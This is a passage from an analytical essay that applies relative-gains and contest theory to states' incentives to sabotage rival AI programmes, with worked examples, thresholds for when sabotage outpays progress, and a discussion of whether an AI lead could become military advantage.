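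Most writers on the subject have thought that an offensive advantage makes states worse off. Ambitious governments expect attacks to succeed. Governments that would prefer peace may attack out of fear, because if war is coming they would rather attack than defend. Even in peace, states have to spend more to deter each other.

Bressler and colleagues accept much of this but argue that the harm does not keep growing as offence gets stronger. States are best off when defence is very strong, worst off when offence has an intermediate advantage, and somewhat better off again when offence is very strong. This can happen with the numbers used above. Lasting peace is worth 10 to each state if each needs to spend only 0.1 on arms, but only 6 if deterrence requires each to spend 0.5. If both instead spend 0.1 and attack at once, with even chances of winning, each can expect 7.15, which is better than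 a peace worth 6.

In the fuller versions of the model, states choose how much to arm, and a war can consist of several operations. Arms make the most difference when neither attackers nor defenders have an advantage. When attackers have a very large advantage, striking first matters more than having a slightly bigger army, so states spend less on arms. The war also tends to end sooner, because an attack is more likely to be decisive than to end in stalemate. The surviving state then no longer needs an army to deter the other.

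In Japan, for example, hundreds of warlords fought each other from about 1467, and none could easily conquer and hold large areas. Oda Nobunaga, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu used new technology and better military organisation to unite the country by about 1600, and more than two and a half centuries of peace followed. China's Warring States period, which began in 475 BC, ended in a similar way in 221 BC, after better siege technology helped the state of Qin conquer the other states in nine years.

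These cases show that conquest can end a long series of wars, but they are a poor guide to what any one state should want. The figure of 7.15 is the average of about 13.4 for the winner and 0.9 for the loser. That average doesn't reassure a state that expects to lose, and a state whose rival has a growing lead has good reason to expect that.

Governments have also been bad at recognising when offence has the advantage. Bressler and colleagues list attackers who expected a quick victory and got years of fighting, among them Japan in Korea in 1592, Austria-Hungary in Serbia in 1914, Germany in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq in Iran in 1980. They stress that strong defence remains the best situation, and that states do better to unite by agreement than by war. These mistakes also matter for Powell's argument because B's decision to attack depends on what B believes fighting will cost, so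 A may be in danger even when an attack would ruin them both.

### Which technologies would make a lead dangerous

These models imply that a state that wants only absolute gains has a military reason to worry about a rival's lead in a technology when the rival would lose little by using force, the lead would help the rival win, and the rival cannot reliably promise not to exploit it.

Besides its losses in battle, a state that uses force can lose trade, turn other states hostile and face retaliation from the victim. If the victim has nuclear weapons, that retaliation may be enough to outweigh anything the attacker could gain. Technology can change how much an attacker stands to lose. For example, a weapon that disabled an enemy's army without killing anyone might make war more likely, because governments would risk less by starting one.

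The lead must also produce a victory before the other side catches up. Suppose that B's lead gives it a probability p of seizing A's 15 units, and that B still loses 8 units by fighting. B expects to seize 15p, so it attacks only if p is above 8/15, or about 53 per cent. A country that invents a better variety of wheat becomes richer, but its chance of winning a war next year hardly changes. It might use the extra wealth to buy more weapons in ten years, but by then its neighbours could be growing the same wheat. A way of finding hidden submarines could change its chance of winning much sooner.

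Finally, a reliable promise would remove the danger even if an attacker would lose little by fighting and was certain to win. With f at 8, B would like to promise A that it will not attack, because A would then sign and B would get 15 instead of nothing. But once the deal is signed, B can get 22 by breaking its word, and A knows this. B may be able to reassure A by giving up something it would need for an attack, or by sharing the technology so that it no longer has a lead. Giving something up is easier with objects than with knowledge, because an inspector can watch a government dismantle a missile but cannot check whether its scientists have forgotten how to build one.

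These conditions can hold to different degrees. Suppose B would gain by attacking, and A thinks B will break its promise with probability q. A's expected loss is then 15 × p × q, leaving aside its losses from the fighting itself. A refuses the deal only if this exceeds the 10 it would gain. If B would win 60 per cent of the time and A is sure that B will attack, the expected loss is 9, so A still signs. But A would then be willing to give up as much as 9 to take away B's ability to attack. A state can therefore have a strong reason to set back a rival it is still willing to trade with.

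## When harming a rival pays more than advancing

Suppose A has another billion dollars that it can spend either on its own AI or on damaging B's. The first option raises A's payoff by a, and the second lowers B's payoff by b. Grieco used his formula to explain why states turn down deals, but a little arithmetic also turns it into a condition for choosing between these two options.

### The basic condition

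The rearranged formula is U = (1 + k)V − kW. Progress therefore adds (1 + k)a to A's utility and sabotage adds kb, so sabotage pays more when:

b/a > (1 + k)/k

The right-hand side equals 1/λ, the inverse of the positional weight. If λ is 0.5, sabotage has to take more than 2 units from B for every unit A could have gained.

| k | λ | Sabotage pays more when b/a is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
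| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Very large | Almost 1 | 1 |

If a billion dollars could either add 1 to A's payoff or take 1.5 from B's, A would improve its own AI if k, the weight it puts on the gap between their payoffs, were 1, and sabotage B if k were 4. But if sabotage would take less from B than the same money would add to A, even a state that cares almost only about the gap would choose to improve its own AI, because that would change the gap more in its favor.

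Dividing U by 1 + k gives V − λW, which ranks outcomes in the same order as U. This form is easier to work with because a unit gained by A counts as 1 and a unit lost by B counts as λ.

### Spillovers and retaliation

So far, progress has helped only A and sabotage has hurt only B. In practice B's scientists may read A's papers, and A's firms may sell to the B firms that lose business. Let s be the share of A's progress that B also enjoys, t be A's own loss for each unit that B loses, and r be the expected cost of retaliation for each unit of money that A spends on sabotage. Progress is then worth a(1 − λs) to A, and sabotage is worth b(λ − t) − r. Sabotage pays more when:

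b(λ − t) − r > a(1 − λs)

The table shows the effect of each term when λ is 0.5 and a is 1.

| What A expects | Sabotage pays more when b/a is above |
|---|---|
| No spillovers and no retaliation | 2 |
| B enjoys half of A's progress (s = 0.5) | 1.5 |
| A loses 0.2 for each unit B loses (t = 0.2) | 3.33 |
| Both spillovers (s = 0.5, t = 0.2) | 2.5 |
| Both spillovers, and retaliation costing 0.3 (r = 0.3) | 3.5 |

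Close economic ties can protect a rival or make sabotage more attractive. If B can copy half of what A discovers, A gets less relative advantage from the discovery, and damaging B looks better by comparison. Ties protect B when A shares B's losses. Beviá and Corchón, whose work Chowdhury and Gürtler discuss, modelled an extreme case in which players divide their joint output according to how much each contributed, so a saboteur gets a larger share of a smaller total. If t is as large as λ, A loses at least as much from B's setback as the setback is worth to A, and no sabotage is efficient enough to be worthwhile.

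A government can also keep the money or spend it on hospitals. Suppose payoffs are in billions of dollars, λ is 0.5, a is 0.5 and b is 1.5, with no spillovers or retaliation. Spending $1 billion on sabotage is then worth 0.75 to A and spending it on progress is worth only 0.5, so A does best by keeping the money. A high b/a ratio may only mean that progress has become a poor investment.

### A taste for being ahead, or a prize for being ahead

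The condition is the same whatever the source of λ. Suppose A cares only about its own payoff. Each unit of its AI performance brings it ordinary economic benefits worth 1, regardless of B's performance. The state that is ahead also gets a prize worth 50, such as control of a disputed strait, and each unit by which A improves its position relative to B raises A's chance of getting the prize by 2 percentage points.

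One more unit of performance is then worth 1 + (0.02 × 50) = 2 to A. Taking a unit from B changes the gap by the same amount but brings no ordinary benefits, so it is worth 1. A's λ is therefore 0.5, the same as if there were no strait and A's k were 1. If the strait were worth 200, gaining a unit would be worth 5 to A and taking one from B would be worth 4, so λ would be 0.8, the same as with no strait and a k of 4.

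If A passed up an improvement worth 1 to set B back by 3, a historian could infer that λ was at least a third, leaving aside spillovers and retaliation. But the choice, like a refused deal, would not show whether A disliked the gap itself or feared what B might do with its lead, so the condition cannot settle the dispute between Grieco and Powell.

Studies of people suggest that both motives exist. In a survey reported by Chowdhury and Gürtler, Drago and Garvey (1998) found that Australian employees helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance, as one would expect if they were competing for a prize. In a laboratory experiment, Charness and colleagues (2014) paid participants a fixed amount regardless of rank. When participants knew how they ranked and could pay to damage each other's performance, some did so anyway, presumably because they cared about rank itself.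 This gives some support for treating k as a preference, though a cabinet deciding whether to attack a foreign laboratory has much more to lose.

### When only one side can win

The preference matters even less if the whole payoff is a prize that one of two states will win. Let the prize be worth 1 and let p be A's chance of winning it. A's expected payoff V is p and B's expected payoff W is 1 − p. Putting these into Grieco's formula gives:

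U = (1 + 2k)p − k

For any k, including zero, A's utility rises whenever p rises. It doesn't matter to A whether p rises because A has improved or because B has got worse, so A chooses whichever way of raising p takes fewer resources.

The longer condition gives the same answer. In this contest, every unit A gains is a unit B loses, so s is −1. Every unit B loses goes to A, so t is also −1. With no retaliation, the condition becomes b(λ + 1) > a(1 + λ), which is true whenever b is greater than a, whatever λ is.

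A state with a taste for relative gains would spend more in total, on both effort and sabotage. If each side's payoff also includes what it spends, the taste makes winning worth 1 + λ times as much to A relative to its own money, which is at most double. That is why selection doubled spending on fights in Konrad and Morath's two-player case.

In Chowdhury and Gürtler's basic model, competitors care only about their own prizes and costs. Each adds sabotage until the cost of another unit equals its expected benefit, which is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the gap between the winner's and the loser's prizes. Suppose the gap is 100 and another unit of sabotage would raise competitor A's chance of winning by 3 percentage points. The unit is worth 3 to A, so A adds it if it costs 2. If the gap shrinks to 50, the unit is worth only 1.5 and A doesn't add it.

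Lazear (1989) proposed that employers reduce sabotage by narrowing this gap, although a narrower gap also gives people less reason to work. The Spanish football league made the opposite change when it raised the reward for a win from two points to three. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2014), as cited by Chowdhury and Gürtler, found that teams then fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls. The extra defenders seem to be weak evidence of sabotage, since stopping goals is an ordinary part of the game, but the increase in fouls is good evidence that a bigger prize encourages harm as well as effort.

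An employer can narrow the gap between winning and losing by paying the winner less and the loser more. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that nobody designs the contest in a war. Two governments could still narrow the gap by agreeing to share a technology, but either could break the agreement.

### Whether leaders or laggards have more reason to sabotage

In the example of the strait, only the difference between A and B mattered. Economists often assume instead that a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Suppose A's performance is 200 and B's is 100. The table shows how each state's chance of winning changes if it adds 10 to its own performance or takes 10 from its rival's.

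| State | Chance of winning now | After adding 10 to its own performance | After taking 10 from its rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the leader | 66.7% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| B, the laggard | 33.3% | 35.5% | 34.5% |

Taking 10 units from B's performance is worth about twice as much to A as adding 10 to its own, because only the ratio between them matters here and 10 units are 10 per cent of B's performance but only 5 per cent of A's. For the same reason, B gains about twice as much from adding 10 units to its own performance as from taking 10 from A's. Measured in performance, λ is therefore about 2 for A and about 0.5 for B.

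By contrast, most evidence from sport suggests that weaker competitors sabotage more. Balafoutas and colleagues (2012), whom Chowdhury and Gürtler cite, studied judo world championships and counted illegal moves meant to hinder an opponent as sabotage. These moves were more common among lower-ranked fighters and against higher-ranked opponents. Deutscher and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in German professional football. Their explanation is that weaker competitors get less out of honest effort, which here means a lower a. If λ is 0.5 and b is 1.5 for both sides, a leader with an a of 1 prefers progress, while a laggard with an a of 0.6 prefers sabotage because b is above its threshold of 1.2.

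Leaders sometimes have reason to foul. Corral and colleagues (2010) found that after the Spanish league increased the reward for a win, teams that were ahead in a match became more likely to have a player sent off. A team leading by one goal with five minutes left gains little from a second goal and a lot from preventing an equaliser. A government that believed it was close to winning an AI race might similarly see more to gain from sabotaging its rival than from advancing further. A government that was behind might also choose sabotage if it had run out of good ways to improve.

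### A rivalry coefficient for AI

Some recent models of AI competition directly include a nation's concern with its rival's capability. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes a nation that builds up its own AI while choosing which of an adversary's capabilities to degrade, and an adversary that faces similar choices. The model assumes that national power depends on total computing capability, measured in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ calculations per second). One could therefore measure a and b by how much computing capability a billion dollars adds at home or removes abroad. But the model is a diagram of causes and effects and doesn't include the quantities needed to compare a and b.

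*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient" greater than zero. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) This has the same form as V − λW, with ψ in place of λ, so sabotage increases security more than progress does when b/a is greater than 1/ψ.

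Catalini and colleagues apply the formula to safety rather than sabotage. They assume that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. A country that pauses to do this work falls behind, so each country does as little of it as it can. They use the same coefficient for rivalry between AI companies.

They call the result a prisoner's dilemma, but the formula alone produces one only if ψ is greater than 1. Suppose both countries have a capability of 10 and racing adds 4.

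| ψ | Both pause | Only this country races | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 1.5 | −5 | −1 | −11 | −7 |

Racing is the better choice for each country in both rows, and would be even if ψ were zero, because it adds 4 to the country's own capability. But when ψ is 0.5, both countries prefer racing together to pausing together, so they face no dilemma. They would face one if racing also harmed each of them by more than 2 units. Catalini and colleagues have such a harm in mind, the risk from badly aligned AI, but the security formula does not include it.

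They also set no upper limit on ψ, whereas λ in Grieco's formula always stays below 1. If ψ is 1.5, sabotage is worthwhile even when it sets the rival back only 0.7 units for each unit of progress given up. That would be odd for a state that cares only about the gap. It makes more sense for the leader with 200 units of performance against its rival's 100, or for a government that fears what its rival's AI could do however good its own AI is.

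Cutting corners on safety also affects the choice between progress and sabotage. If skipping tests lets A raise a from 1 to 1.5, and ψ is 0.5, sabotage is the better choice only if b is above 3, instead of 2. An agreement that made both countries keep their tests would bring a back to 1 and the threshold for b back to 2, so it could make sabotage more tempting unless it also covered sabotage.

### Root's model of mutual sabotage

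Root (2026), of the American research institute RAND, models sabotage in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. His first model is a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both sides adopt a policy of sabotage in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

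If each country grows fastest when both cooperate, the desire for growth cannot explain sabotage, because neither country has a reason to stop cooperating. For sabotage to be worthwhile, either governments must value something besides their own growth, or a country that sabotages alone must grow faster than it would under mutual cooperation, while the two countries together grow more slowly.

Here is an example of the first possibility, using numbers that are not Root's. Suppose cooperating means spending on one's own AI and leaving the other country's alone. Progress adds 1 to a country's own payoff, sabotage subtracts 3 from its rival's, and there are no spillovers.

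| A's choice | B's choice | A's own payoff | B's own payoff | Value to A if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Progress | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sabotage | Progress | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Progress | Sabotage | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Sabotage | Sabotage | −3 | −3 | −1.5 |

If A cares only about its own payoff, it chooses progress whatever B does, since it gets 1 rather than 0 if B chooses progress and −2 rather than −3 if B chooses sabotage. If A's λ is 0.5, it chooses sabotage whatever B does. If B has the same λ, it also chooses sabotage, and each ends up with −1.5 instead of the 0.5 they would get if both chose progress.

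The result also depends on how well sabotage works. If sabotage took only 1.5 from the rival, progress would be the better choice in every case, because b/a would be below 2. As long as payoffs add up like this, both governments end up sabotaging each other under the same condition that makes one government prefer sabotage.

A prize can produce the same outcome even when neither country cares about relative gains. In this version, each country counts only its own payoff, but one of them also wins a prize worth 6. Each has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice, and a lone saboteur has a 90 per cent chance. On average, each country gets 4 if both choose progress and 0 if both choose sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 5.4 and its victim gets −1.4. Sabotage is again the better choice whatever the other country does, even though it reduces their combined payoff from 8 to 4 if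 one country sabotages, or to 0 if both do. If the prize were worth 2, both would choose progress.

We should therefore expect mutual sabotage only if either λ or the prize is large enough and sabotage is effective for its cost. Whether this describes the United States and China depends on those quantities, and calling their rivalry a prisoner's dilemma does not show how large they are.

### Wonder weapons, repetition and striking first

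Root then adds complications one at a time, and finds that each strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable.

Breakthroughs on the way to AGI could produce "wonder weapons", which can be treated as a larger prize for the leader. In the strait example, the b/a ratio at which sabotage becomes worthwhile fell from 2 to 1.25 when the prize rose from 50 to 200.

His finding about repeated play is more surprising, because Axelrod and Keohane expected repetition to help cooperation. Repetition would help with the numbers in the last table. Suppose both countries sabotage each other forever after the first act of sabotage. A gains 0.5 in the present round by sabotaging first and loses 2 in each later round, so it will refrain if it values the next round more than a fifth as much as this one.

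Repetition could have the opposite effect if an early attack left the victim unable to retaliate, as when a defeated state drops out of the game in Powell's model. If A values each round at 0.9 of the one before, A benefits from attacking when the attack has more than about a 78 per cent chance of permanently ending B's ability to retaliate. That threshold is high for sabotage, which may only delay a programme. Early rounds could also matter more than later ones if a lead grew by itself because better AI helped its owner build still better AI.

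Root's other addition is the pre-emptive strike, an attack made because the other side seems about to attack. In the table, expecting sabotage did not affect A's choice, because B's attack took 3 units from A whatever A did. The expectation does matter if B's attack would destroy a share of whatever A builds. Suppose a is 1 and λ is 0.5. If A expects to lose 40 per cent of its new work, a falls to 0.6, and sabotage becomes worthwhile when b is above 1.2 instead of 2. B can make the same calculation about A, so each side's expectation of sabotage gives the other more reason to commit it. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, participants likewise put in less effort when others could sabotage them.

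Striking first can also protect what A already has. If each unit that B loses saves A 0.2 in damage, t is −0.2, and the b/a at which sabotage becomes worthwhile falls from 2 to about 1.4. However, Root finds a possible path to cooperation when he adds the risks AGI would pose to both countries.

### Changing returns, uncertain effects and later rounds

The condition assumes that every billion dollars is equally productive, but A will usually fund its best research projects first. Suppose the first billion spent on progress adds 1 and each further billion adds 20 per cent less than the one before, giving 0.8, then 0.64. If λ is 0.5 and each billion spent on sabotage takes 1.5 from B, that billion is worth 0.75 to A. A should then spend two billion on its own AI and the third on sabotage. Sabotage may also have diminishing returns, which helps B, if A attacks the easiest targets first and later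 attacks do less damage. In practice, a and b therefore describe the effects of the next billion, and most governments that engage in sabotage would also keep investing in progress.

λ can change too. In Powell's model, it falls to zero once the rival's lead is too small to win a war. Lieshout, in his own version of realism, assumes that a state wants each further unit of a good less than the one before, which helps to explain why states do not pursue security without limit.

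Governments also have to guess at a and b. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that people rarely record sabotage, so there is almost no field evidence about it outside sport. A government planning a secret operation may not know what its target is worth to the rival or whether the rival has a spare. The condition also treats an attack with an even chance of taking 6 from B or nothing as equal to a certain loss of 3, but real governments may not. Lieshout thinks states generally avoid risks when they stand to gain and accept them when they stand to lose, which would make a government that saw itself falling behind more willing to try an operation that might fail.

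Finally, the condition compares the effects of a single decision, but progress and damage may last for different lengths of time. Suppose progress adds 1 to A's payoff every year from now on, while sabotage takes 3 from B this year and B repairs half of the remaining damage each year. If A values each year at 0.9 of the one before, the progress is worth 10 and the damage about 5.5. The ratio b/a is then about 0.55 instead of 3, too low for A to choose sabotage at any λ that Grieco's formula allows. But an AI system can go out of date quickly. If A's improvement also lost half its value each year, the ratio would be 3 again, and a state with a λ of 0.5 would choose sabotage.

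## Why the number of states matters

When B is A's only rival, harming B improves A's position against everyone it competes with, but if A also competes with C, D and E, its position against those three stays the same. A political scientist and an economist independently drew similar conclusions from this.

### Snidal's argument

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal accepted that pursuing relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, and even thought it gave scholars a good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. A small example suggests why. Suppose A and B get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 1. With these payoffs, states that care only about absolute gains face no dilemma, because each does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate. But if A's positional weight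 (λ) is 0.5, it values mutual cooperation at 4 − 2 = 2 and defecting alone at 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A then defects whatever it expects B to do, and so does B if it has the same λ.

If λ is below one third, A still prefers to cooperate when its partner does. Cooperation is more fragile in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, scored from 4 to 1. For repetition to keep A cooperating in that game, A must value the next round at least 0.5 times as much as the present one. A λ of only 0.2 raises that threshold to about 0.64. This fits Snidal's second claim, that relative gains matter much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

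His third claim is that relative gains matter even less when there are more than two competitors. Take the trade deal that gives A 10 and B 15, which A turned down when k was 3. Now add a state C, which gains nothing from the deal. If A compares itself with the average of the other two, that average is 7.5, less than A's own 10. The deal is now worth 10 + (3 × 2.5) = 17.5 to A, so A signs. B still gets more than A, but signing puts A ahead of C, and if A refused, B could make a deal with C instead.

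Snidal's model covers only cooperation between two states while others stay outside, according to a grant summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. The summary disputes his conclusion for public goods, which benefit everyone. For example, suppose A can pay 1 for a discovery that gives every state 3, including A. A then gains 2 and each of the others gains 3. If λ is 0.8, the discovery is worth 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 to A, whether there is one other state or ten.

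### Sabotage in larger contests

In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Konrad (2000) reached a similar result for lobbying, where interest groups can promote their own cause or undermine a competitor's. He called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. As Chowdhury and Gürtler explain, working harder makes a competitor more likely to beat every opponent, but sabotaging one opponent makes it more likely to beat only that one. All the other competitors also benefit from the sabotage, without contributing to it.

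Suppose each competitor has a performance of 100 and its chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. The table shows how competitor A's chance changes if it raises its own performance by 10 or lowers one rival's by 10.

| Number of competitors | A's chance now | After adding 10 to its own performance | After taking 10 from one rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 52.4% | 52.6% |
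| 3 | 33.3% | 35.5% | 34.5% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 21.6% | 20.4% |

With three competitors, the victim's chance falls by 2.3 percentage points. A gets half of that, and the third competitor gets the other half without doing anything.

There is little direct evidence on how the number of contestants affects sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a laboratory experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008) in which the number made no difference. But the experiment did not test Konrad's argument, because each act of sabotage reduced the output of all the saboteur's opponents and so no bystander could benefit.

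Elections provide a better test, because a candidate can attack one opponent at a time. In *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, Gandhi, Iorio and Urban studied American non-presidential primaries from 2000 to 2008. In a 2016 summary for a general audience, they report that elections with two candidates were twice as likely to see negative advertisements as those with more. Two-candidate races may differ in other ways, such as being closer, but the difference in negative advertising is large and in the direction Konrad's argument implies.

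Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari (2023), in *Positive spillovers from negative campaigning*, used experiments to test who benefits from an attack in a three-way race. The attack did not harm the targeted incumbent, but it reduced support for the attacker and largely benefited the third candidate. Voters thought the attacker was less cooperative and less likely to lead a successful government. Part of this result depends on voters knowing who made the attack, so that part may not apply to secret sabotage, although a bystander can benefit from secret sabotage too.

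### The threshold with more than two states

The condition for two states, that sabotage pays more when b/a is above 1/λ, is easy to extend. Suppose there are n states and A compares itself with the average of the other n − 1. Progress still adds a to A's own payoff. Taking b from one rival now lowers the average by only b/(n − 1), which is worth λb/(n − 1) to A. Without spillovers or retaliation, sabotage pays more when:

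b/a > (n − 1)/λ

| Number of states | Threshold if λ is 0.5 | If λ is 0.8 | If λ is almost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The last column also applies to the contest above, where a small increase in A's own performance raises its chance of winning n − 1 times as much as an equal reduction in one rival's performance. Snidal's and Konrad's results therefore have the same cause, which is that progress improves A's position against all its rivals, while sabotage improves it against only one.

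If an attack damages every rival equally, as in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, it lowers the average by the full b, and the threshold returns to 1/λ regardless of the number of states.

The formula also assumes that a unit lost by a small state matters as much as a unit lost by a large one. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that states compare percentage gains instead, and that new states now appear mainly when an existing one breaks up. He finds that, under those assumptions, concern with relative gains can still inhibit cooperation in many conditions as the number of states grows.

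Suppose B has 100 units and A destroys 10 of them, a loss of 10 per cent. If B first splits into two states with 50 units each, destroying 10 units of one costs it 20 per cent, but the average loss across the two is still 10 per cent. Sabotage is therefore worth as much to A as before, even though A now has two rivals. But it is doubtful that a government worried about invasion should mind growth of 20 per cent in a small neighbour as much as in a large one. The argument is also weaker when new competitors appear by catching up rather than through a split, as is usual in a technology.

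### When one rival matters most

Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. In their 1993 exchange, as Grieco and colleagues record, Snidal answered with another proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without those assumptions.

Snidal had already allowed, however, that relative gains might affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are much more central than the rest. The simple average hides this possibility because it gives every rival the same weight. Let w be the share of A's concern that falls on B, with the shares for all A's rivals adding up to 1. The threshold for sabotaging B is then:

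b/a > 1/(λw)

The presence of many minor states does little to protect a major one from sabotage. With five states and equal weights, w is 0.25, and if λ is 0.5 the threshold is 8. If 90 per cent of A's concern falls on B, the threshold for sabotaging B drops to about 2.2, close to the 2 that applies when B is the only rival. If the other three states share the remaining 10 per cent equally, the threshold for sabotaging any one of them is 60.

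Something similar happens in contests in which only the best performer wins. If A expects B to beat everyone else, A can win only by beating B, and weakening the others would not help. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace the idea to Shubik's (1954) work on three-person duels, in which the best shot may not have the best chance of surviving because the other two may both aim at him first. In three-person experiments by Gürtler and colleagues (2013), players who were ahead at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage, and the prospect of this discouraged players from working hard early on. A state near the front of a technology race might likewise hold back or hide its progress.

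Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, argued that gaps in economic gains are less dangerous when there are several great powers. Alliances can shift, so a state is unlikely to make itself safer by trading less with one of the others. In support, he examined Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and America's trade with Japan before the Second, and concluded that relative economic gains had not been very important in either case. Both pairs of countries later fought each other, so the cases are better evidence of how governments behaved than of how they should have. Liberman also expected that security worries about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. That forecast relied partly on there being several great powers, so it is weaker where two of them are much stronger than the rest.

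### Competitors near the AI frontier

In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest AI models available to the public. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind. If we count countries, there are two competitors near the frontier, and with λ at 0.5 the threshold for b/a is 2. If we count companies, there are at least four competitors, and the threshold is at least 6.

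The number of competitors to count depends on who is making the decision. A company that damaged one competitor would share the benefit with all the others, and it could also be taken to court. A government that thinks of AI as a contest between countries would count two competitors.

The number of companies still matters to that government because it affects b, the damage that sabotage does to the rival country. Suppose the rival has three companies with performances of 100, 95 and 90, and its national capability equals the performance of its best company. An attack that lowers the first company's performance by 30 reduces national capability by only 5, because the second company is then the best. Having several companies protects the country only if they are close in performance and can be damaged separately. An attack on something they all depend on, such as a shared supply of chips or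 electricity, could set back all three.

Allies make it harder to count a state's competitors. If the United States minded gains by Britain, Japan and South Korea as much as gains by China, it would be one of five competitors and its threshold would be 8. Few people would expect it to, and Grieco thought k was lower between long-term allies. If 5 per cent of America's concern about others' gains went to each ally and 85 per cent to China, the threshold would be about 2.4. China might regard the same countries as part of an American bloc, and then it too would see a contest between two sides.

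Third countries could still affect the choice by gaining from a fight between the leaders. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has a performance of 100, China 90 and a third country 60, and that each country's influence equals its share of the total. If the two leaders each cut the other's performance by 30, they fall to 70 and 60. The American share drops from 40 to about 37 per cent and the Chinese share from 36 to about 32, while the third country's share rises from 24 to about 32 without any effort. If the third country had started at 10 instead of 60, its share would have risen only from 5 to about 7 per cent, and the American share would have stayed at 50.

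A country close behind the two leaders gives both of them a reason for restraint, because it would gain if they sabotaged each other. That reason is weaker for a leader that is friendly with the third country. If American allies were in third place, the United States could tolerate their gains more easily than China could, so the prospect of helping them would discourage China more than the United States from starting a round of mutual sabotage.

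## Whether an AI lead could become military advantage

A government that cares only about its own country still has a high λ for AI if it believes that a rival with better AI could defeat it. Writers on AI call the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two degrees of military superiority. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance.

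The case for a high λ has five steps: advanced AI gives large military advantages, a modest lead is enough to gain them, the lead lasts or grows, the leader can use it against a nuclear-armed state, and the leader cannot credibly promise restraint.

Suppose that being ahead brings a prize worth 1,000, but only if all five steps hold. As in the example of the strait, each unit of AI performance also brings ordinary benefits worth 1 and raises the chance of being ahead by 2 percentage points. A government that gives each step an 80 per cent chance, provided the earlier ones hold, puts the chance of all five at about 33 per cent, and its λ is about 0.87. A government that gives each step a 30 per cent chance puts the total at about 0.2 per cent, and its λ is about 0.05. Because the chances multiply, moderate disagreement about each step can lead two governments to opposite conclusions about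 sabotage.

### What AI could do for an army

Hendrycks and colleagues list weapons that AI might make possible, including new kinds of drones and cyberweapons that suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. But their main argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect it to speed up the invention of every later weapon, and they compare a country that was the only one to have it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could plausibly bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

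James Fearon doubts that inventions would turn into military power so quickly. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he imagines an AI with a brilliant design for a swarm of drones. Someone still has to build the factories and work out many details of production, and then an army has to learn to use the drones. The people involved have different aims and don't share everything they know. Fearon concludes that the largest military gains may go to whichever country best uses AI to improve its arms industry, and that this probably depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

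*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies. On that view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics could limit how much AI helps to make them.

This objection is weaker for cyber operations, which need no new factories. Fearon accepts that a state could gain a great deal, at least for a while, if its AI could disable an enemy's communications and find every intruder in its own. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides had similar abilities, he thinks the effect might slightly favor peace, because neither could be confident that its systems would work on the day of an attack.

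He guesses that AI would favour defenders in land warfare, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance and targeting would make that more dangerous. Early adopters could still win limited wars. Drones, for example, helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

### How far ahead the United States is

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index. By this measure, American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap might reach nine months. The causes included export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a better one.

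Other measures suggest a much smaller lead. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October.

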